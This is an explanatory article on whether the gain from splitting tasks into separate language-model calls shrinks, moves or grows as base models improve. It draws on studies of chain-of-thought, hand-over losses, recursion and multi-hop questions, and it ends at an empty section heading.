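# How gains from task decomposition change as base models grow stronger

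## What task decomposition is and how its gain is measured

Task decomposition means splitting a task into smaller tasks, solving those separately and combining the results. With large language models, it usually means making several calls to a model where one might have been enough. Developers adopted it around 2022, when models often failed at problems whose individual steps they could manage. Models have since become far stronger, and it is unclear how this has changed the benefit of decomposition. Strong models might no longer need it, or they might be the only ones that use it well. The answer matters to anyone who pays for the extra calls, and to AI safety researchers who hope to build a very capable system out of many calls to a weaker one.

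Suppose a company wants to know which of its twenty supplier contracts renew automatically unless it cancels by the end of March. It could paste all twenty into one prompt. In this single call, the base model (the language model without any help) does the whole task in one context, which is the text it has to work with during that call. The company could instead decompose the task into several calls, known as nodes. One call, the splitter, turns the question into a smaller one to ask of each contract. Twenty more calls, the solvers, read one contract each, and a last call merges their answers into a list. The decomposition gain is the accuracy of this whole system minus the accuracy of a single call by the same base model. If the single call sorts 80% of the contracts correctly and the decomposed system sorts 90% correctly, the gain is 10 percentage points.

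The gain can also be negative. If contract 7 renews only because of a clause in contract 2, a solver given only contract 7 cannot know this. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran mathematics problems through a chain of four calls, each of which received only the output of the call before it. In an extreme case among their 21 models, Google's small open model gemma-3-12B solved 79.5% of the problems in a single call and 15.0% through the chain, a decomposition gain of −64.5 points.

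### Steps in one context and steps in separate calls

People use "decomposition" both for chain-of-thought, where a model writes intermediate reasoning in a single context before its answer, and for the arrangement in the contracts example, where separate calls do the steps and each gets only part of the problem. *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) defines reasoning as decomposing a task into simpler subtasks, which covers both. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes implicit decomposition, which uses one call, from explicit decomposition, which uses several. A model that reasons through all twenty contracts in one context still has the first thirteen, and its notes on them, when it reaches the fourteenth. A solver called separately for contract 14 has only that contract and whatever the splitter wrote, so it has less to distract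 it but also less information to use.

Confusing the two can change the sign of the result. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to one model, a relative of Claude 1.3. It got 79.7% right when it answered directly after some worked examples, 86.0% with chain-of-thought, and 85.6% when it wrote and answered subquestions inside one call. When each subquestion went to a fresh context, accuracy was 81.8%. Separate calls therefore gained 2.1 points over direct answers but lost 4.2 against chain-of-thought. The model is obsolete and the study mainly aimed to make reasoning more faithful, but the choice of baseline still matters. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on school arithmetic problems, where it got 32.8% right with direct answers, 93.5% with chain-of-thought,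 and 92.5% when one call wrote a plan and later calls carried it out. Nearly all of the apparent 60-point gain from splitting therefore came from writing out steps. On a different task, working the answers to five trivia questions into a story, chain-of-thought scored 49.6% and the planned version 62.5%, so separate calls did help there.

In 2022 a single call usually produced a direct answer unless the user asked for steps. Newer reasoning models write long chains of thought unprompted. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and a simple output format but not the reasoning itself. The model's responses grew longer on their own, and its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Asking such models for steps now does little. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value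 of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured gains of about 3 points for two OpenAI reasoning models and a loss of 3.3 for one of Google's. The old baseline, a direct answer without reasoning, isn't available for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. Its thinking is always on, and Anthropic's documentation says a request to disable it returns an error. A fair single-call baseline today includes whatever reasoning the model writes on its own, so it is much harder to outperform than the one early decomposition methods beat.

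### Two schemes that depend on the gain

Iterated amplification is a training scheme for tasks that no human can do or even judge well, such as designing a transit system. In the version described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person breaks a question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce this team's answers in one step, and the process repeats with the improved model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for a human answering with access to model M, and training keeps pushing M to imitate Amp(M). This assumes that the team outperforms a single copy of the model. The gain can be small, and Christiano and colleagues thought 10% would be plenty, but it has to stay above zero as the model gets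 stronger. If it falls to zero, training stalls, and if it turns negative, the model learns to imitate something worse than itself. Their experiments couldn't show whether the gain would stay positive on realistic tasks, because they used five toy problems and a hand-written program to decompose them.

HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised relative of the scheme. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. This helps only if the questions get smaller at each level, with each Hugh answering what he can and splitting what he can't. Every node in the tree is the same ordinary person, and how much more the tree can do than one Hugh is disputed.

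### Points, errors and the ceiling

Whether the gain from decomposition shrinks as models grow stronger can depend on how it is measured. If decomposition raises a weak model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%, the gain is 20 percentage points for the weak model and 5 for the strong one, but the error rate halves in both cases.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
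| Single call | 60% | 90% |
| Decomposed system | 80% | 95% |
| Gain in points | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 50% | 50% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Gain in points if all twenty contracts must be right | 1 | 24 |

In percentage points, the strong model's gain is a quarter of the weak model's. But decomposition halved both models' errors, from 40 in a hundred to 20 for the weak model and from 10 to 5 for the strong one. The share of errors removed, which is the gain divided by the single call's error rate, is therefore the same for both. In log-odds, the logarithm of right answers over wrong ones, the gain declines mildly. The last row scores the job as a whole, so one misread contract makes the whole list count as wrong. If errors are independent, the strong model gains far more by this measure, since its chance of a perfect list rises from 12% to 36%, while the weak model's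 rises from almost zero to 1%.

None of these is the correct measure in general. They agree on whether the gain is positive, which is what matters most for iterated amplification. But points alone are a poor guide for comparing models of different strength, because of the ceiling effect. A model that scores 95% by itself can gain at most 5 points, so on any test that is easy for strong models, their gains in points will be small no matter how well decomposition works.

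In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) had a strong model turn written policies into small programs, mostly made of yes-or-no questions, which weaker models then answered. Over four policy-checking tasks, the weakest of three models averaged 63% in a single call with an optimised prompt and 83% through the programs, while the strongest went from 89% to about 92%. The gain thus fell from 20 points to about 3, which Mazza and Levi attribute to stronger models having less room to improve. The programs removed a bit over half of the weakest model's errors and roughly a quarter of the strongest's (estimated from rounded averages), so the gain still shrinks by this measure, but much less than it does in points. The models ran with reasoning switched off, which weakens the single call, and the search could always fall back on the undecomposed task, so a clearly negative gain was unlikely to appear.

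Because the gain is calculated by subtracting single-call accuracy, noise alone will make a plot of gain against single-call accuracy slope downwards. A model that has an unlucky run on the baseline looks weaker, and its gain looks larger. Bu and colleagues flag this kind of overlap between the axes in one of their own plots. Ranking the models by a separate test avoids this problem.

### Equal computation

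Giving each of twenty contracts its own solver also allows more reasoning about each one. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, put several unrelated tasks into one prompt and counted the tokens (word pieces) of reasoning that models spent on each. With k tasks in the prompt, the reasoning per task shrank roughly in proportion to k^−0.54 (the median across models and datasets). At that rate, each of twenty contracts in one prompt would get about a fifth of the reasoning it would get in its own call.

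Extra computation can look like a benefit of decomposition. When prompts contained six graduate-level science questions instead of one, the score of a small distilled model, R1 Qwen 7B, fell from 49.1% to 23.6%, while Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points. Splitting up the prompt therefore seems to help the weak model much more than the strong one. But with separate prompts, the small model also used five times as many tokens per question, while Opus 5 used only about a fifth more. Extra computation may explain some of the difference in their gains.

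So a fair test gives the single call as much computation as the decomposed system. It can think for longer, or answer several times and take the most common answer. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, found that this kind of voting, on a comparable budget, frequently beat more elaborate strategies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, turned the requirement into a rule: credit a gain only against a baseline that used at least as much of the resource in question, and rule a gain out only against one that used no more. The apparent gain then comes apart into two terms:

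apparent gain = (system − best single-agent result on the same budget) + (that result − one plain call)

He applied this to published results on debate, where several copies of a model answer the same question and then read each other's answers. The same accounting works for debate, although it isn't decomposition, since every copy has the whole problem. One plain call scored 67.0% on average, a vote over five samples 74.7% and debate 71.5%. Debate was therefore 4.5 points better than a plain call but 3.1 points worse than the vote, which used less computation. Among published comparisons with both kinds of baseline, 53 of 123 wins over a plain call were not wins over repeated sampling, though most of those 53 were small enough to have been noise.

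Testers often can't match resources exactly. Twenty solvers running in parallel may use as many tokens as one long call but finish much sooner, so a tester has to state which resource is being matched. Some models don't allow a fixed budget. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* page, Claude decides how much to think on each request, and Fable 5.2 rejects a manual token limit, so testers can only choose a coarse effort setting and count the tokens afterwards. Matching matters less for iterated amplification, because a team that wins by using more resources still gives the model something better to imitate. But if a vote among five answers would have done as well, the gain can't be credited to decomposition.

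### Three hypotheses

The fading hypothesis is that the gain shrinks towards zero, perhaps below it, as the base model improves. A strong model can work through the parts in its own chain of thought, so separate calls add cost and lose information. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) cites earlier work in which benefits at equal computation are concentrated in weaker models or harder settings, and diminish or even reverse as models improve. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports almost flat scores on tasks that surrounding software had already split up, across nine models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable. If scores with decomposition stay flat while single-call scores keep improving, the gain has to fall.

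On the moving hypothesis, the gain shifts to harder tasks. One model may need decomposition to handle twenty contracts, while its successor needs it only for two thousand. Tran and Kiela argue that separate calls become competitive when a model uses a single context poorly, for instance because it is long or noisy, and this problem could keep recurring as inputs get longer. On a fixed set of questions, the moving and fading hypotheses both predict a shrinking gain, so only experiments that vary task difficulty can distinguish them. The difference matters for iterated amplification, which could still work if decomposition helped only on tasks at the limit of the current model's ability.

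The growth hypothesis is that the gain rises as models get stronger, because strong models are better at dividing a task and combining the answers. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) covers systems in which a model writes code that calls models on pieces of a long input. Allowing deeper nesting of these calls made Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, worse on average. Its code often contained syntax errors, whereas GPT-5 made far fewer, and the extra calls spread them. The gain on a single task can both grow and fade, rising while models are learning to split the task and falling once they can do it in one call.

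## How step errors and hand-over losses make the gain depend on model strength

A short calculation shows how the same split can be useless to a very weak model, valuable to a better one and harmful to a strong one. Suppose that checking a supplier contract takes four steps: find the renewal clause, see whether an amendment changed it, work out the last day for giving notice, and compare that day with the end of March. Four solvers do one step each and pass their results down the line. Let p be the probability that a solver gets its step right, and q the probability that a hand-over keeps everything the next solver needs. N steps have N − 1 hand-overs between them, so the chain succeeds with probability

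p^N × q^(N−1)

and splitting pays if this exceeds s, the accuracy of a single call. The accuracy that goes missing because q is below 1 is the hand-over loss.

The figures below are illustrations, not measurements. They all assume four steps and q = 0.97.

| | Very weak model | Middling model | Strong model | Strong model, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call (s) | about 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
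| One step in its own call (p) | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| All four steps right (p^4) | under 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Chain, with hand-overs | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Gain in points | under 1 | +38 | −6 | +38 |

Splitting helps here only because a step is easier in a call of its own. If a model did each step equally well inside a single call, s would equal p^N and the hand-overs could only make things worse. The middling model gets the whole task right 10% of the time in a single call, although four separate steps at 85% would give 52%. It therefore loses 42 points by doing everything at once, but would lose fewer than 5 to the hand-overs. Separate steps would lift the strong model only from 90% to 92%, and the hand-overs would then take away 8 points. Even with perfect solvers, three hand-overs at 0.97 limit the chain to 91%, so a model whose single call does better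 than that can't gain from this split. The very weak model gains little because it can't do the individual steps.

In the last column the strong model gets a harder task and the gain returns, as the moving hypothesis predicts. This result depends on the assumption that the harder task is too hard for a single call while its parts stay manageable. If the parts became so hard that p fell to 0.30, the strong model would be no better off than the very weak one. A task can also be harder because it has more steps. With 20 steps, p = 0.98 and q = 0.97, the chain succeeds only 37% of the time, so splitting would help only if the single call succeeded less often than that.

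### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that the task is split correctly. If the splitter gets the plan right nine times out of ten, the success rate of the strong model's chain drops from 84% to 76%, and that of the middling model's chain from 48% to 43%. When the base model also splits the task, a weak model will probably get the plan wrong more often, which makes its gain even smaller.

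Multiplying the step accuracies also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose half of the contracts are clearly written and the solvers never fail on them, while the other half are badly written and each solver gets 70% of its steps right. The average is still 85%, but all four steps are right 62% of the time instead of 52%, because the errors are concentrated in the same contracts. When errors cluster like this, the formula underestimates how often a chain succeeds.

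Not every task fails at the first error, either. *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) represents a decomposed system as a graph of model calls and ordinary programs, and bounds the error in each node's output by a function of the errors in its inputs. The function depends on the task. If several calls count the digits in separate pieces of a string and a program adds up the counts, the total error is at most the sum of the separate errors, and it can be smaller because an overcount can cancel an undercount. If several calls write code and tests pick out a version that works, only one call has to succeed. In the paper's counting experiments, cutting the string into smaller pieces made the total more accurate for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-4-Turbo. These conditions favoured splitting, because a program did the cutting and adding without mistakes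 and the models had to answer without writing out any steps.

Finally, q may depend on the model. The strong model in the table would break even if each hand-over kept a little over 99% of what mattered, and a strong model might well write notes that good. Hand-overs can also keep much less than 97%. If they caused all of gemma-3-12B's loss in *The Decomposition Tax*, each one kept only about 57%.

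### Long chains reward reliable steps

The longer a chain is, the more a small improvement in each step matters. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how many steps a model can take before the chance of a flawless run falls to a chosen level. Assuming independent errors, a constant p and no self-correction, the chance reaches one half after

ln 0.5 / ln p

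steps. This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. A test of single steps would register that improvement as less than one percentage point, yet it makes the chain ten times as long.

Unreliable hand-overs remove most of this gain. With q = 0.97 between steps, the same improvement in p lengthens the chain from about 18 steps to 23, and even perfect solvers wouldn't reach 24. A developer who switches to a better model gets the full benefit only if the hand-overs are about as reliable as the solvers.

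To measure this, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested got the first step right almost every time, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But when answering without reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its error rate had been constant, it would have gotten at most about 95.5% of steps right. Its first-step accuracy was well above that, so its accuracy must have fallen in later steps.

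Part of the reason was that the models' own mistakes stayed in their context. When the experimenters replaced the earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but mistakes in it still lowered their accuracy. Showing a model only its most recent turns reduced the problem. This is one way a separate call can raise p, since a solver with a fresh context doesn't receive the earlier errors unless the hand-over includes them. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so splitting no longer offered them this particular advantage.

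A single call that uses chain-of-thought also works through many steps, so it too benefits when each step becomes more reliable. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions four models from 2025 could do in one reply while still getting the total right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, and newer models should manage more. By the horizon formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Claude-4 Sonnet could not reliably add 1,000 numbers in one reply, but GPT-5 could. Splitting up that sum could therefore have helped Claude-4 Sonnet a good deal but GPT-5 very little, and GPT-5 would have needed a longer sum before splitting became worthwhile.

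### Voting on steps and voting on answers

Repeating a step and taking the majority answer is another way to raise p. If three calls each have an 85% chance of being right, independently of each other, at least two of them are right with probability

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Voting on every step raises the success rate of the middling model's chain from 48% to 71%. Voting on the whole task would not help this model if its wrong answers tended to agree, because only 10% of its single calls are right and a majority of three would be right about 3% of the time. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one. It can still pick the right answer from a model that is right 30% of the time if the errors are scattered over many different answers, but not if they are mostly the same. Splitting can thus turn a task on which voting fails into steps on which it works.

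The comparison reverses for the strong model. Three votes on each of four steps use about as much computation as three complete answers, if each step takes a quarter of the work. Voting on the steps brings the strong model's chain to 91%, the limit set by hand-over losses, while voting on complete answers brings the single call from 90% to 97%. Equalizing computation therefore strengthens the case for splitting with the middling model but weakens it with the strong one.

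All of this assumes that the voters fail independently. They are usually copies of one model reading the same text, so an ambiguous clause may mislead all of them. If two thirds of the errors at p = 0.85 are shared, a vote of three reaches only 89%, and adding more voters cannot raise accuracy above 90%. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma3-12B as many tokens for voting at each turn as it would have used for a chain-of-thought. Voting helped only slightly, far less than the chain-of-thought did. Shared errors could explain this, but the researchers didn't measure how often the samples failed together, and they note that voting competes well with longer reasoning in mathematics.

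### The best number of steps

Cutting a task more finely makes each piece easier but leaves more pieces to get wrong. Somewhere between the two there should be a best number of steps, and several groups have looked for it in chains-of-thought. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, write the accuracy of a solution with N steps as

A(N) = α × [(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^N

Here α is a constant, σ is the chance that the model poses the wrong subquestion at a step, and E is the chance that it answers a subquestion wrongly. E falls when the steps get smaller or the model gets stronger. σ depends only on the size of the whole task, so every extra step adds the same risk, much as an extra hand-over does in the simple model. They prove that accuracy rises to a peak and then declines as N grows. The number of steps at the peak is higher for a larger task and lower for a stronger model. In their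 simplest version, a model that can handle twice as many operations per step needs half as many steps.

They checked this on small GPT-2 networks trained to add up lists of numbers, controlling how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, one network got 96% right with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. Networks with more layers did best with fewer steps. For longer sums, it was best to use more steps and put more additions in each, rather than just add steps of the same size.

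The evidence from full-size models is less clean. For each of 30 hard competition problems, Wu and colleagues collected 60 solutions of varied length from each Qwen2.5 model. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. In a separate sample of 100 questions, the small model's best length was greater on the questions it got wrong more often. This kind of evidence is hard to interpret because a model may write a long solution when it has already gone wrong. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares several solutions by the same model to the same question. On mathematics tests, the shortest solution was more accurate than a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points, depending on the model. But that doesn't mean the longer solutions would have been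 right if they had been cut short. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that incorrect responses are much longer than correct ones, which is what one would expect if models write more when they have trouble with a question. The GPT-2 experiment avoids this problem because the experimenters set the length, but it covers only addition.

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best length in a different way. They treat answering as a choice among A possible answers and derive an upper bound on the error that grows as A^(2/d), where d is roughly the number of independent ways in which prompts can differ. A series of small choices can cover the same answers as one large choice because the numbers of options multiply, while the errors only add. If d = 4, the error grows with the square root of the number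 of options. A direct choice among 10,000 answers then has an error of 100 in arbitrary units. Two successive choices among 100 options each have a combined error of 20, four choices among 10 have about 13, and fourteen yes-or-no choices have about 20. With only four possible answers, a direct choice has an error of 2 and two yes-or-no choices have about 2.8, so splitting increases the error.

In this theory, splitting helps when there are many possible answers, however long the solution is. The best number of steps is (2/d) × ln A. Nadgir and colleagues argue that this number falls as models improve, because a larger model represents more of the differences that matter between prompts, which corresponds to a higher d. In their formula, more training data shrinks the errors of direct and stepwise answers by the same factor, so the gain in points gets smaller while the share of errors removed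 stays the same. Their tests on small networks fit the theory. With Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3, the error was usually lowest at an intermediate length, but they say this doesn't settle whether real models have an optimum, and the hardest group of competition problems showed no clear one. The theory also assumes that the model can tell which next steps are plausible, which may not hold for open-ended work.

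Training seems to push models in the same direction. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, Gan, Hao and Liu (2026) trained models from three families with reinforcement learning and found that their reasoning settled at longer lengths for harder mathematics and shorter lengths for the larger models in each family. Five different training algorithms led to similar lengths. The paper attributes this to a trade-off between reasoning too little to reach a solution and reasoning so long that the model starts relying on accidental details of the prompt. The theory is abstract, and parts of it rest on quantities that nobody can compute, so the measured trend is more convincing than the explanation.

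However, stronger models do not always need fewer steps. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) found that accuracy peaked at a particular response length for each pairing of 15 models and ten tasks. The best length was longer for reasoning models than for ordinary chat models, although many of the reasoning models were more capable. DeepSeek-R1's responses also grew longer as training improved it, whereas Wu and colleagues saw responses shrink as they trained a Qwen2.5 model on programming problems. These results can be consistent if training moves a model towards its best length from wherever it starts, and if learning to check and revise makes long reasoning more useful. The evidence that the best length falls with capability is strongest for models of different sizes that had similar training.

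Lee and colleagues also separated two kinds of difficulty by describing each task as a machine that moves from state to state, then varying the number of moves and the number of possible states. The best length correlated strongly with the number of moves, at 0.80 on average, but only weakly with the number of states, at 0.23. Tracking five swaps therefore takes only a little more writing with many objects than with a few, but tracking fifty swaps takes much more.

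The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is for the model. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy depended on length mainly for questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at almost any length and stayed low on the hardest ones. The illustrative table has the same pattern, with a large gain only for a model that can do the parts of a task but not yet the whole task.

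These studies support an inference about the gain from separate calls, though none of them measures it. If a stronger model does best with fewer steps even when all the steps share a context, it should also do best with fewer separate calls, since each call adds a hand-over that the shared context doesn't have. For a fixed task, the best number of calls may then fall to one as models grow stronger, though a harder task raises it again.

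### Recursion and computations too long for one context

Separate calls let a model carry a computation further than a single fixed-size context allows, and better step accuracy can't replace that advantage. A chain-of-thought uses up context as it grows, so it can only go so far before the context is full. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a model that can pause, write a subquestion and hand it to a fresh copy of itself. The copy starts with an empty context, may call further copies, and returns only its answer. The paused contexts are stored, so the model only has to read one context at a time.

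They prove that if each context can hold S tokens, such a model can solve any problem that takes an ordinary computer a number of steps exponential in S. Without recursion, the same context allows at most about S² steps. For example, the model can use small contexts to simulate a long run of a simple computer that writes symbols on a tape. Each call finds which symbol is in a certain place at a certain time. The answer depends on a few facts about the moment before, which the call gets by making further calls. Each context needs only the original problem and two numbers for the place and time, and about 20 binary digits are enough to number a million moments.

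If calls can be nested only to a fixed number of levels, the system can solve only problems that a single model could solve by regularly summarising its notes and discarding the old ones. This limit applies to the contracts system, which has a single layer of solvers. Every call in the proof also has room for the original problem, so the theorem doesn't show that recursion helps with a document too long for one context.

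This is a proof that a suitable model exists. It allows whatever weights the problem requires and assumes that every step and hand-over is perfect (p = q = 1). A trained model may never acquire those weights, and its errors accumulate. To have even odds of completing a million steps without an error, it would need to make fewer than one error in 1.4 million steps. The nesting can also become exponentially deep, and unless the system stores its answers, copies may repeatedly work out the same facts. Exponential computation still takes exponential time, even when each context is small.

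Yang and colleagues' own experiments show how far a trained model can be from this ideal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve logic puzzles recursively, trying one assumption per call and backing up when it led to a contradiction. It correctly answered 98% of the easy puzzles, 95% of the medium ones and 64% of the hard ones, which were not in its training. Guessing would give 50%. Larger models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B scored about 50% on the hard puzzles, but they had no special training for the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about recursion itself.

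In a second, better-matched experiment, small networks of the same design learned to search for a forced win in Go on a four-by-four board, some with recursive calls and others with ordinary chain-of-thought. When the search was longer than any in training, the recursive networks reproduced all of it correctly 38.5% of the time and the chain-of-thought networks 1.0%. On positions like those in training, the scores were 91.8% and 73.4%. When only the final verdict (win or lose) on those positions was scored, the figures rose to 99.2% and 96.9%, partly because a network can name the right winner after a faulty search.

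## Evidence from chain-of-thought prompting and multi-hop questions

When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, asking for written steps helped only strong models, those with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and some did worse than when they answered directly. They resembled the very weak model in the illustrative table above, which can't do the individual steps.

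Two other methods from 2022 made the subquestions explicit. In least-to-most prompting, a model lists simpler subquestions and then answers them in order, with its earlier answers added to the prompt each time. Decomposed prompting sends each subtask to a separate handler, which can be another model call with its own prompt or an ordinary program.

### An instruction that became redundant

By 2025, telling a model to think step by step had much less effect. Meincke and colleagues tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly, an instruction to think step by step, and no instruction. For the five models without built-in reasoning, the step-by-step prompt raised average accuracy over direct answers by between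 4.4 points (GPT-4o-mini, within the noise) and 13.5 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash), and answers took 35% to 600% longer. For the three reasoning models, average accuracy changed by only about 3 points in either direction, while answers took 20% to 80% longer.

Written steps also made some models less consistent. The share of questions answered correctly in all 25 tries fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This standard is strict because a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on each try would still fail at least once in 25 tries about 22% of the time. Meincke and colleagues suggest that the steps helped on hard questions but sometimes led to errors on easy ones.

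The small effect on reasoning models shows that the instruction has become redundant, but the steps may be as useful as ever. Reasoning models write steps anyway, so the experiment compared answers that used steps with answers that used slightly more. Even many of the models without built-in reasoning wrote a short chain of thought without the instruction. Measuring how much the steps help requires a comparison with answers given without any steps. For models from early 2026, the difference is still large. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, asked GPT-5.4 questions that each connect four facts. It got 49.2% right when it answered directly and 70.8% with a chain of thought.

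### Splitting tasks for models that already reason

A model that reasons at length may still fail to divide a task into sensible parts. *D-CORE* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, using tasks in which a model has to call software tools such as a currency converter or an airline's booking system. Qwen3-8B scored between 78% and 89% on the two main groups of single-request tasks, but only 33.0% in conversations with several turns. xLAM2-8B, a model of the same size trained specially for tool use, scored 69.1% in those conversations without long reasoning. Qwen3-8B's reasoning there was often long, but it contained very little planning of subtasks and a great deal of second-guessing, a pattern the researchers call "lazy reasoning".

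The researchers then replaced each request with a list of subtasks drafted by Qwen3 and ran them one after another. Accuracy on the multi-turn tasks improved. In one worked example, the original request took 1,616 tokens of reasoning, while its three subtasks took 799 in total and produced the correct result. Extra computation can't explain the improvement in that case, though a single example is weak evidence.

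Xu and colleagues then trained the models to split tasks themselves. A model worked backwards from the correct tool calls to a plan, solved each subtask, and learned from the assembled solution, and then went through reinforcement learning. This raised the 8B model's multi-turn score from 33.0% to 63.8% and the 14B model's from 36.6% to 67.4%. The trained models plan their subtasks within their own reasoning, so training can apparently give a model much of what an outside splitter provides. Size alone helped much less, as the untrained 32B model scored only 43.1%.

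A bad plan can ruin a task even when its steps are easy. In one case, a customer wanted to return several items, including a garden hose and a backpack from the same order. A version of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning made a separate subtask for each item. The tool call for that order had to list both items, but the model was working on the garden hose and left out the backpack. Another version made one subtask per order and returned both items.

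### The compositionality gap

When a model fails at tool use, it is hard to tell whether it lacked a skill or failed to combine the skills it had. Multi-hop questions make this easier, because the model must use one fact to find the next and researchers can test each fact separately. For example, "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" takes two hops, from the book to John Boyne and from Boyne to 1971. Researchers call the intermediate answer, here Boyne, the bridge.

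In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on multi-hop questions. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose parts it all answers correctly. Larger models answered more of the single-fact questions correctly, but the gap did not shrink. They also proposed self-ask, a prompt format that did narrow the gap. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can give the final answer. All of this happens in one context, so self-ask is a structured chain-of-thought rather than a set of separate calls.

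In newer models, the gap does shrink with size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested models on four two-step tasks, giving them ten worked examples and having them answer immediately. The tasks were translating a word's opposite into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country a park is in, and giving the birth year of a book's author. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion. In the OLMo 2 family, it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion. The improvement slowed with size, however, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned 405B Llama than for the 70B one. These results don't strictly conflict with those of 2022, because the tasks and prompts differed. The gap also varies widely by task, ranging from 20% to 100% for one small Llama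 model over a wider set of 18 tasks.

Written reasoning made a large difference too. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, had a gap of 18%. DeepSeek's gap was 41% without built-in reasoning and 31% with it. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that o4-mini is proprietary, so other differences between it and GPT-4o may have contributed. GPT-4o also had a larger gap than the biggest Llama. When models must answer immediately, their general ability doesn't predict very well how often they can combine two facts.

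### Gaps caused by unreliable memory

Part of a measured gap may come from facts that a model recalls unreliably. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, depending on the wording, and always combines them correctly. It would still get 19% of the two-hop questions wrong, even if it had answered both parts correctly when asked separately. Splitting the questions wouldn't prevent these errors, because separate solvers would recall the facts just as unreliably.

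Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, tried to remove this part of the gap. They wrote 390 questions about dates and the order of events, and counted a failure only if the model answered several paraphrases of every fact consistently and each subquestion correctly. Checking only the subquestions, as earlier studies did, gave failure rates 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points higher. Unstable knowledge therefore inflates the gap but doesn't account for most of it.

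The remaining failures depended heavily on training. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had almost equally stable knowledge but very different failure rates on two-fact questions. Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, failed on none of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12%, and DeepHermes-3, which learned by imitating written reasoning, on 47%. Each model was tested on only 17 to 25 of these questions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. On questions that combined about six facts, all four trained models with enough data failed at least two thirds of the time. Turning on chain-of-thought cut failures by a factor of three to five, which suggests that the models mostly had the ability to work out the answer but lacked the room to do so.

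### An upper limit on the gain

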